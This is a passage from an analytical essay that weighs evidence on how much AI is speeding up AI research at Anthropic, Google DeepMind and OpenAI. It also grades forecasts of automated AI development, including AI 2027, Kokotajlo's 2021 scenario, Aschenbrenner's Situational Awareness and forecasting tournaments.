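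METR therefore treats its figures as a likely lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. It also tested how much selection might matter by using assumptions that favoured AI, which gave an overall speedup of 20%. This is some evidence against a very large hidden effect, but no reanalysis can measure the speedup on tasks that developers didn't submit.

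The trials are also becoming harder to run. Many developers now have several agents working at once and do something else while they wait, which makes the time taken by any one task difficult to measure.

### What staff report about themselves

Surveys give much higher numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x.

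Speed and value differ because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. If a researcher uses AI to do 160 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, her speedup is 4x. But if 100 of those 160 hours are for charts and dashboards she would never have made by hand, only 60 are for work she would have considered worth doing without AI. If the charts and dashboards are worth very little, the gain in value is closer to 1.5x.

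Even the figures for value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. In the two cases where it could see their work, it was confident that the respondents were exaggerating. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

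Respondents to the same survey estimated that the value of their work in March 2025 was 1.3 times what it would have been without AI, rising to 2 times in March 2026. Their median prediction for March 2027 was 2.5 times. That prediction is not yet due, and it will be hard to score except by asking the same people again.

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff show the most dramatic results, with the average reported uplift rising from about 1.25x to about 4x in the seven months to April 2026. METR suspects that respondents compare how long their current tasks take with how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which would count all the charts and dashboards. Greenblatt also seems unconvinced. In an article that Wiblin cites, he wrote that a real fourfold gain would make him expect advanced AI much sooner.

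A better argument for a gain of at least 2x comes from Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day, and Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies an uplift above 2x for individual researchers from coding agents alone (METR's *Notes*). Anthropic's research as a whole could still have sped up by less.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. This is a share of the work, but the formula gives a rough idea of what it could mean for speed. If people spent no time on that 26% and AI did nothing for the rest, the whole would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. People still supervise the 26%, which lowers the figure, and AI helps with much of the other 74%, which raises it. The share was tiny in February, so any speedup it caused must have been very recent.

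### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure research speed without relying mainly on what staff believed. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

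METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The main evidence METR could publish was that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

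The result depends a lot on the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4x. METR suggested that the difference could arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

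Outsiders cannot check the most important part of this because of the redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic withheld it on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster.

Anthropic's own public estimate, in its August risk report, had been lower, at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean about 1.3x.

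The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

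Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had predicted a much smaller speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x this year. The prediction does not resolve until the end of December, but it looks too low for Anthropic. It would be about right for the industry if the 1.4x figure is the better estimate, because attributing 80% of the extra 0.4 to AI gives a speedup of about 1.3x.

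### Was it the AI, or a new way of training?

AI progress had already sped up once, before coding agents were good enough to have caused it. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with much more reinforcement learning. Three of Epoch AI's four measures showed an acceleration. The fourth was a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on.

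In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong page of brief posts, the blogger nostalgebraist used this history to question METR's explanation. Most of the 2024 acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up like this until late 2025, when its pace also about doubled. If AI assistance had caused a separate doubling, one might expect the leading models to be improving at four times the original pace by now, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

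This objection is serious, and METR accepts part of it, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But METR also saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist could not, and newer data suggest a continuing change. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could fit steady progress with a single jump when Mythos appeared. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that harder to believe, and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is therefore considerably better than the evidence that AI caused 80% of the speedup.

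### Steady progress at Google, a sudden change at OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

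A month later, by contrast, senior Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported his remarks, from an interview published on 29 November, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements could both be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be helping a great deal just to keep progress steady. The October report also describes measured progress up to that point, whereas Kavukcuoglu was talking about the latest releases. Still, an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the company's own index, and he gave no figure for the speedup.

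OpenAI's data show the most abrupt change. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. It is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that came next. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

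The sevenfold ratio looks large because of the slow period, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Most of the improvement came from post-training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

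The sudden improvement also has a plausible explanation that has little to do with AI assistance. A LessWrong user called gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used computing power that it had not been able to use well before. gw does not claim to be certain, but considers this the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

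The measurements may have problems. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the figures account for this. The sample of unseen code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Loss is therefore a poor measure of the overall pace of development when so much of the progress comes from that later stage of training.

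### How the results fit together

| Evidence | When | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | February to June 2025 | Time per task | 0.84x |
| METR's second trial | From August 2025 | Time per task | 1.04x to 1.2x, probably too low |
| METR's survey | February to April 2026 | Reported value of a person's work | 1.4x to 2x |
| Anthropic's staff survey | April 2026 | Reported productivity | About 4x |
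| Google DeepMind's index | October 2026 | Pace of model improvement | No significant change |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | October 2026 | Pace of model improvement | About 2x |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Since February 2026 | Pace of one stage of training | 7.1x |

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. The developers in the first trial used tools more than a year older than those Anthropic's staff used in April 2026. The developers were also maintaining code they knew extremely well, while research engineers write a lot of new code for experiments that may run only once.

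Most of the remaining gap between staff surveys and overall progress could come from the two limits described earlier. Suppose AI makes 60% of research work four times as fast, so researchers as a group are 1.8 times as productive. Suppose also that progress depends equally on their work and on computing power, so that multiplying the work by *k* multiplies progress by the square root of *k*. If computing power grows no faster than before, progress becomes only 1.35 times as fast. A company could easily miss an effect of that size in a noisy index, especially if new ideas were getting harder to find.

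The same assumptions make METR's figure for Anthropic look high. For AI to make progress 1.7 times as fast, researchers would have to be 1.7², or 2.9, times as productive. If AI made the tasks it helped with four times as fast, it would have to help with 87% of their work. That seems high given that Claude led only 26% of the work there in August, although "leading" a task is a much stricter standard than speeding it up. METR's figure could still be right if computing power matters less than these assumptions imply, or if AI is helping researchers get more from each chip. Otherwise, AI's contribution is probably smaller than METR guessed.

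The difference between the companies may also be real. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents early, and its staff use them unusually heavily. Google DeepMind's steady index is no evidence against a speedup at Anthropic, and Anthropic's acceleration is only weak evidence of one at Google.

Together, the results make it likely that by late 2026 AI was speeding up its own development at Anthropic, by between a modest amount and a factor of two. They do not show the same for the whole industry.

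### Forecasts that the loop would close

In 2025 the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, guessed that the self-improvement loop on algorithms would probably be closed by December 2026. His guess covers only software, so it doesn't require AI to design or make chips. The deadline is the end of this month.

The verdict depends on what "closed" means. If AI only has to contribute substantially to the algorithms that train its successors, the prediction was met on time. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, and OpenAI's researchers credit their coding agent with helping to find key ideas for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. But a closed loop more naturally means one that runs without people, and on that reading the prediction is not yet due and will almost certainly be missed. People still supervised the work that Claude led in August, and OpenAI's agents did very little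 high-level planning. The gain was also only 9% per point, below the 15% required for a self-sustaining loop in the model by Cunningham and colleagues.

If "probably" meant 65%, a miss would give Dalrymple a Brier score of 0.42 and a log score of −1.5 bits, the same as Amodei's scores for his forecast about 90% of code. Dalrymple's miss would be more respectable, though, because AI went from helping marginally with research to helping substantially during the forecast period.

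In an open letter in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now, and that superintelligence was in sight. The verdict is "cannot be scored", because the first claim describes what Meta was already seeing and the second has no date. The general direction has held up well at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the evidence from those companies doesn't show how much Meta's own research has sped up.

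Other forecasts gave probabilities, which will make them more useful once their deadlines pass. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked in a small pilot how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before the end of the decade. The median estimate was 20% among AI experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on general questions.

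This forecast is not yet due. Only the top of METR's range for Anthropic comes close to a threefold acceleration, and the estimate that includes other developers is less than halfway there. But an acceleration of any size was still speculative when the panel answered. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described a slowdown, a steady rate of progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. The experts' median will get a Brier score of 0.64 if progress triples in speed and 0.04 if it doesn't, while the superforecasters' median will get 0.85 or 0.01.

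Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a much bolder forecast: a 60% chance that AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028. This is not yet due either. Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research by the same date at just under 30%. If both events happen, Clark's Brier score will be 0.16 and Greenblatt's about 0.49. If neither does, Clark's will be 0.36 and Greenblatt's about 0.09.

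Clark is also one of Chan's co-authors, and their paper gives some support for a date around then. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. Once AI did all the research, they say, the pace of progress would depend on whether the growing AI workforce outpaced the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They call the balance between the two *r*, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. One study's central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

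That condition is very uncertain, since the estimates of *r* come from limited historical data, and a shortage of chips or a few hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress overall. Clark's forecast could therefore come true without an explosion in the pace of progress. An AI that built its successor with no human help, but had to wait three months for each training run and share the same chips, might not be much faster than the people it replaced.

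## How have the year-by-year scenarios held up?

Clark and Greenblatt each put a probability on one event happening by one date. A scenario forecast is a dated story about many events, in which each part follows from the last. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known one about AI development, *AI 2027*. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending, and they repeatedly discarded the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

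A story like this is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 20 independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project therefore grade the story by its pace. After a while, they check whether events are heading in roughly the direction they described, because the pace ratio would be meaningless otherwise. If so, they use the ratio to adjust the remaining dates. At a pace ratio of 0.5, an event 20 months into the story would arrive after 40 months.

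### What *AI 2027* predicted

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. In mid-2025, coding agents start taking instructions through workplace chat and making substantial code changes on their own, while agents that order food or fill in budgets struggle to find users. By early 2026, OpenBrain's Agent-1 knows practically every programming language but is bad at even simple long tasks, like "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Late in 2026, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

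Most of the numbers are in footnotes and supplements. These are the main ones for 2025 and 2026.

| Prediction | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | Mid-2025 | 74.5%, then 80.9% by the end of the year | Met late |
| AI scores 65% on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | Mid-2025 | 72.6% by the end of the year | Met on time or a few months late |
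| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Met late |
| The leading company's annualised revenue is $18 billion | End of 2025 | About $20 billion | Met on time |
| AI companies' revenue triples | During 2025 | Nearly fivefold growth | Met on time |
| AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster | Early 2026 | Perhaps reached at Anthropic by October | Met late at best |
| AI makes algorithmic progress 90% faster | End of 2026 | | Not yet due |
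| The leading company's annualised revenue is $55 billion | End of 2026 | | Not yet due |

The SWE-bench forecast was the furthest off. The best score was forecast to rise from 72% to 85%, but it rose only 2.5 points, a pace ratio of 0.19. Models have almost certainly passed 85% since then, given that Claude Fable 5 scored about 80% on a harder version of the test by mid-2026.

For early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast scores of 80% on OSWorld, 85% on the hacking test Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering. At the end of 2025, the best scores were 72.6%, 82% and 1.13, all close to the forecasts with a few months left.

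The revenue forecast for 2026 may turn out too low. In the spring, extrapolating recent growth rates gave about $60 billion for OpenAI and $100 billion for Anthropic by the end of the year, though the forecasters found it hard to believe that Anthropic would be so far ahead.

In its uplift forecasts, *AI 2027* uses "50% faster" to mean that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in a week and a half without it. That covers better algorithms but not bigger computers, and it includes the time spent waiting for experiments. Because the comparison is with a world without AI help, not with last year, a company could reach 1.5x while its models improved no faster than before. METR's October assessment suggests that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If so, the company passed the early-2026 figure some months late,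 but if the lower estimates are right, the forecast was missed.

### From 65% to 70–90%

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in its scenario. At that rate, the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

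The 65% is an average over categories, while counting all fifteen predictions equally gave 75%. An example with invented inputs shows how the same results can produce figures close to both. If the seven predictions about computing power, most of which were on schedule, had a pace ratio of exactly 1 and the other eight averaged 0.53, the average of all fifteen would be 0.75. With five equally weighted categories, one of them for computing power, it would be 0.62.

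The AI Futures Project compared METR's time horizons at 80% success with the path its forecasting model had implied in April 2025, and found that progress was 1.04 times as fast as predicted. But the graph published with the story mistakenly showed a steeper path that the model had not produced. Compared with that path, the ratio is 0.66. The group corrected the graph in December 2025.

Both ratios are accurate, but 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast because it applies to the graph the public saw, while 1.04 applies to the model, which few readers ran. Even the corrected path soon becomes very steep, reaching tasks of about 120 hours (three working weeks) at 80% success by the end of 2026. On METR's recent trend, the horizon at 50% success would be only about 70 hours by then, and the 80% horizon is several times shorter, so this prediction will probably fail.

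The uplift ratio depends on which starting estimate is used, because the group decided after publication that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than it had thought. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3x to 1.5x, and later evidence showed that it had risen from 1.1x to 1.3x. Progress would be exactly on pace if measured from the corrected starting point, but zero if measured from the original one. The actual case was much like this, since the group's estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario.

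For its August 2026 estimate of 70% to 90%, the group dropped the computing predictions for late 2025 and the old benchmark predictions. It also graded uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public. Dropping one low ratio can raise the average a lot. If five predictions have a ratio of 0.8 and a sixth has SWE-bench's 0.19, dropping the sixth raises the average from 0.70 to 0.80.

The largest remaining error in the August grading was about public attention to AI, which the forecasters had tracked with a survey. The survey showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to them, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. A reader objected that he trusted the survey more than their impressions, and Kokotajlo agreed that people with no other information should. There was also a case for leaving the item out, since public attention doesn't make models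 improve faster. Leaving it out would have raised the grade again.

Small changes in the ratio shift the dates considerably. An event 21 months into the scenario, in January 2027, would happen in August 2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in March 2028 at 60%.

### Changing dates for an automated coder

Kokotajlo's median for the start of an "intelligence explosion" moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the story, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other members had later medians. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining this, to prevent misunderstandings.

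| When | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) |
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated coder |

The forecast dates moved later in 2025 partly because the method changed. In July the group revised its forecasting model, which made the model's median a year and a half later, and it subsequently published a new one, the AI Futures Model. Slow progress on SWE-bench and a lower estimate of uplift also pointed to later dates. The table understates the change for Lifland, because he gave a later date for an automated coder than he had given for a superhuman coder, which is a somewhat harder milestone.

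The group then moved its dates about a year and a half earlier in a single update, because METR's time horizons had grown faster than it expected and coding agents had become much more useful and popular. Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, nine months after its general release. Some AI company researchers whom the group respected also kept predicting even earlier dates for automated AI research, though the group gave this little weight. In August the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

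None of these dates has arrived yet. A median that can move by 18 months in one update is too imprecise to distinguish 2028 from 2029, though it is sensible to change a forecast as evidence arrives.

Lifland's caution has some support. In April 2025 the group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He added more than a year, making his own estimate 2030, because the model might have flaws nobody had noticed. He now thinks 2030 was the better estimate. He still adds time to the current model's results, but less than before.

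### Extrapolating uplift

For the August update, the group looked for an alternative to time horizons, because nobody knows how long a task an automated coder would have to manage. Its favourite is coding uplift. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the simple version of the method tracks uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI adds, and assumes that it grows exponentially. The wait in months is then

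*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Here *u* is the uplift today, *U* is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and *d* is the time the extra speed takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x, 20x and five months. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The answer is quite sensitive to the inputs, as changing one at a time shows.

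| Assumption | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is only 1.2x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 42 months | February 2030 |
| An automated coder needs 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The 1.2x comes from the upper end of METR's second trial, which probably underestimated uplift, and the 32x is the full AI Futures Model's median.

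The doubling time matters most, and it is estimated mainly from Anthropic's surveys of its staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25x to 3x, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo's group lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

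Kokotajlo argues that the surveys can be useful even if employees exaggerate. If employees always report twice the true extra speed, the estimated level is wrong but the estimated doubling time is right. This argument fails if the exaggeration has been growing, which seems likely, because better agents do more of the low-value extra work that inflates such answers.

He was struck that the methods based on uplift, time horizons and revenue all gave about the same date, although he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but one person chose all the inputs, and the group acknowledges that its members may have subconsciously favoured numbers that fit their existing views.

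### Kokotajlo's essay from 2021

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because of a scenario its lead author had written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) used the same method to describe each year from 2022 to 2026.

The essay's best prediction about AI development was for 2025. Kokotajlo wrote that making models bigger would no longer be "what's cool", and that developers would instead make them run longer in "bureaucracies" before answering. He meant systems in which a model writes notes to itself, or several copies divide up a job and check one another's work. Reasoning models and teams of agents fit this description well, so the verdict is "met on time". His prediction that AI assistants would finally work for serious economic tasks in 2026 was also met on time.

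He wrongly predicted that developers would get there by training language models on games, starting with the negotiation game Diplomacy. They instead used practice problems in mathematics, coding and web research, as he explains in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

His other passages on AI doing AI work are harder to score:

- In 2023, people worried about AI risk start a big project to automate interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI announced its plan for an automated alignment researcher that July, so the prediction was met on time on a loose reading.
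- In 2024, AI helps to design chips, with an effect that is "small but growing". This cannot be scored, because he named no measure. The easing of the chip shortage that he predicted for the same year did not happen.
- In 2025, AI still has no particularly helpful ideas for alignment research, apart from one that was probably luck. This cannot be scored either, because nobody kept count.

The essay's most important omission is programming. It describes an assistant that could build a professor's website, but barely mentions AI writing the code for new AI systems, which had become routine at Anthropic by 2026. It gives far more space to AI propaganda and censorship, which Kokotajlo now thinks he mostly got wrong.

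Kokotajlo graded the essay himself, with Collier asking the questions. She brought up several of the misses and still found the predictions "frighteningly accurate". In 2021 he had challenged anyone who used his errors against him to produce their own scenario from that year that was just as detailed and more accurate. The challenge is fair, but without rival scenarios from 2021 to compare, it is hard to tell how much of his success came from unusual foresight and how much from assumptions that other well-informed people shared.

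### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team before the company dismissed him in spring 2024, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. That June he published a 165-page essay on where AI was heading. It is an argument from trends rather than a year-by-year story, but it includes dates.

Aschenbrenner's central claim about automating AI development was that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He called this "strikingly plausible", as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The deadline is the end of 2027, so the prediction is not yet due. It will be hard to score even then, because something can be plausible and still not happen. The prediction also combines two jobs that AI is taking over at different speeds. Agents already do much of the engineering but remain poor at deciding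 what to study.

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, expected hundreds of millions of such systems to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. That prediction depends on the first one and is not yet due.

He was more definite about agents, writing that by 2027 "you're going to have something that looks more like an agent, like a coworker". This has come true early in software, where agents now carry out long projects and submit the finished code. For office work in general, the prediction's deadline has not yet arrived.

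Aschenbrenner's explanation of how this would happen held up better than his date. He thought that models in 2024 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week, so a model that could use millions could do months of work. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their mistakes. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the approach has driven much of the progress since. He gave no separate date for this, so it gets no verdict, but few forecasts described a mechanism so accurately.

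He also expected developers to overcome the shortage of training text by using synthetic data, practice and reinforcement learning, though he saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall. He gave no date for this prediction either, but it has held up much better than Epoch AI's 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out.

*How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) used AI models to grade Aschenbrenner's essay. Harris supplied the prompts and framing, Claude checked the main claims against evidence up to March 2026, and Gemini then criticised Claude's analysis in two rounds. Claude found that benchmark scores had broadly met Aschenbrenner's expectations but that the "drop-in coworker" had not arrived. It also gave him a low mark on revenue, because he had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. A reader pointed out that the prediction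 was off by less than a factor of two and that it was not yet April. Harris agreed that the mark seemed harsh and softened the wording.

Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, counted eight predictions about technology and infrastructure that had come true by May 2026 and eight about politics and economics that had failed. He concludes that a scenario with dates predicts steady trends well, such as spending on data centres, but predicts events like elections badly. The pattern is plausible, but the even split depends on which sixteen predictions he picked from a very long essay. The confirmed predictions include models' longer thinking and the shortage of electricity, but not the automated AI researcher.

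### Easy sentences and hard ones

Vivid scenarios may get generous grades because most of their sentences are vague or were safe bets. The AI Futures Project's grading of its own scenario, *AI 2027*, gives some support to this. The group went through the text nearly sentence by sentence, with comments like "This seems fairly accurate", and found most of the qualitative predictions on pace. It admitted that a passage about how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true at publication, and that "this was an easy one". Another passage said that developers would update their models "frequently". A reader gave it a B, or perhaps a B minus, because he had expected daily or weekly retraining and the text never defined the word.

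Such sentences should count for little, as the log score shows. If a scenario's author gives 99% to something that any informed person would have given 95%, and it happens, the author gains log₂(0.99/0.95), or 0.06 bits, over everyone else. If the author gives 70% to something that others gave 20%, and it happens, the gain is 1.8 bits. One bold success is therefore worth about thirty easy ones, but a reader who just counts correct sentences will weight them all equally.

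The objection is much weaker against the numbers. Kokotajlo and colleagues published figures that could be proved wrong, reported that many of them were, and disclosed an error in their own graph. They also marked some of the prose as wrong. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and found that it was zero to two months ahead. In August they judged that they had mostly missed in the section on mid-2026, in which China pools its AI research under state control.

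A pace ratio below 1 may understate how well the later part of the story has held up. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote on his blog that *AI 2027* depicts an unusually fast outcome, at about the 80th percentile. If Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was mid-2028, 38 months after publication, and the story put it in mid-2027, after 26 months, he should have expected a ratio of about 0.68, which is almost exactly the February grade. This doesn't excuse the SWE-bench forecast, because the team gave its near-term benchmark scores as plain predictions and considered everything up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than what followed.

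The most informative predictions to check are those that knowledgeable people disputed at the time. In 2025 one sceptical reader found Agent-1's abilities very plausible but doubted that they would triple AI companies' revenue or make algorithmic progress 50% faster. Revenue grew nearly fivefold, while the speedup in algorithmic progress came later than predicted, if it has come at all.

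## Which forecasters proved reliable?

Kokotajlo challenged his critics to write a rival scenario because one forecaster's record is hard to judge without another to compare it with. Most public predictions about AI also lack such a comparison. Someone who picks easy questions can look better than someone who picks hard ones, so the fairest comparisons come from tournaments and surveys in which many people answer the same questions at the same time. There have been only a few of these, and their questions were mostly about AI's abilities, not about how much of AI development had been automated.

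### Forecasting skill or knowledge of AI?

The largest comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known outcomes. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups among them differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

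On AI progress, the two groups differed more, and both expected too little.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
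| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the experts have an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Both are far worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

The experts were more accurate on these four questions, but that is a very small sample, and the questions aren't independent. Language models became much better at reasoning than people expected, which raised scores on several tests at once. The experts may also have done better because they expected more from technology. Climate specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was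 0.01 million. In all six cases the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

Forecasters also underestimated AI benchmark scores in other contests. Sarma and colleagues describe one that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores that were too low. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. In an older tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, an open crowd also underestimated benchmarks, but it overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of relevant publications (*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

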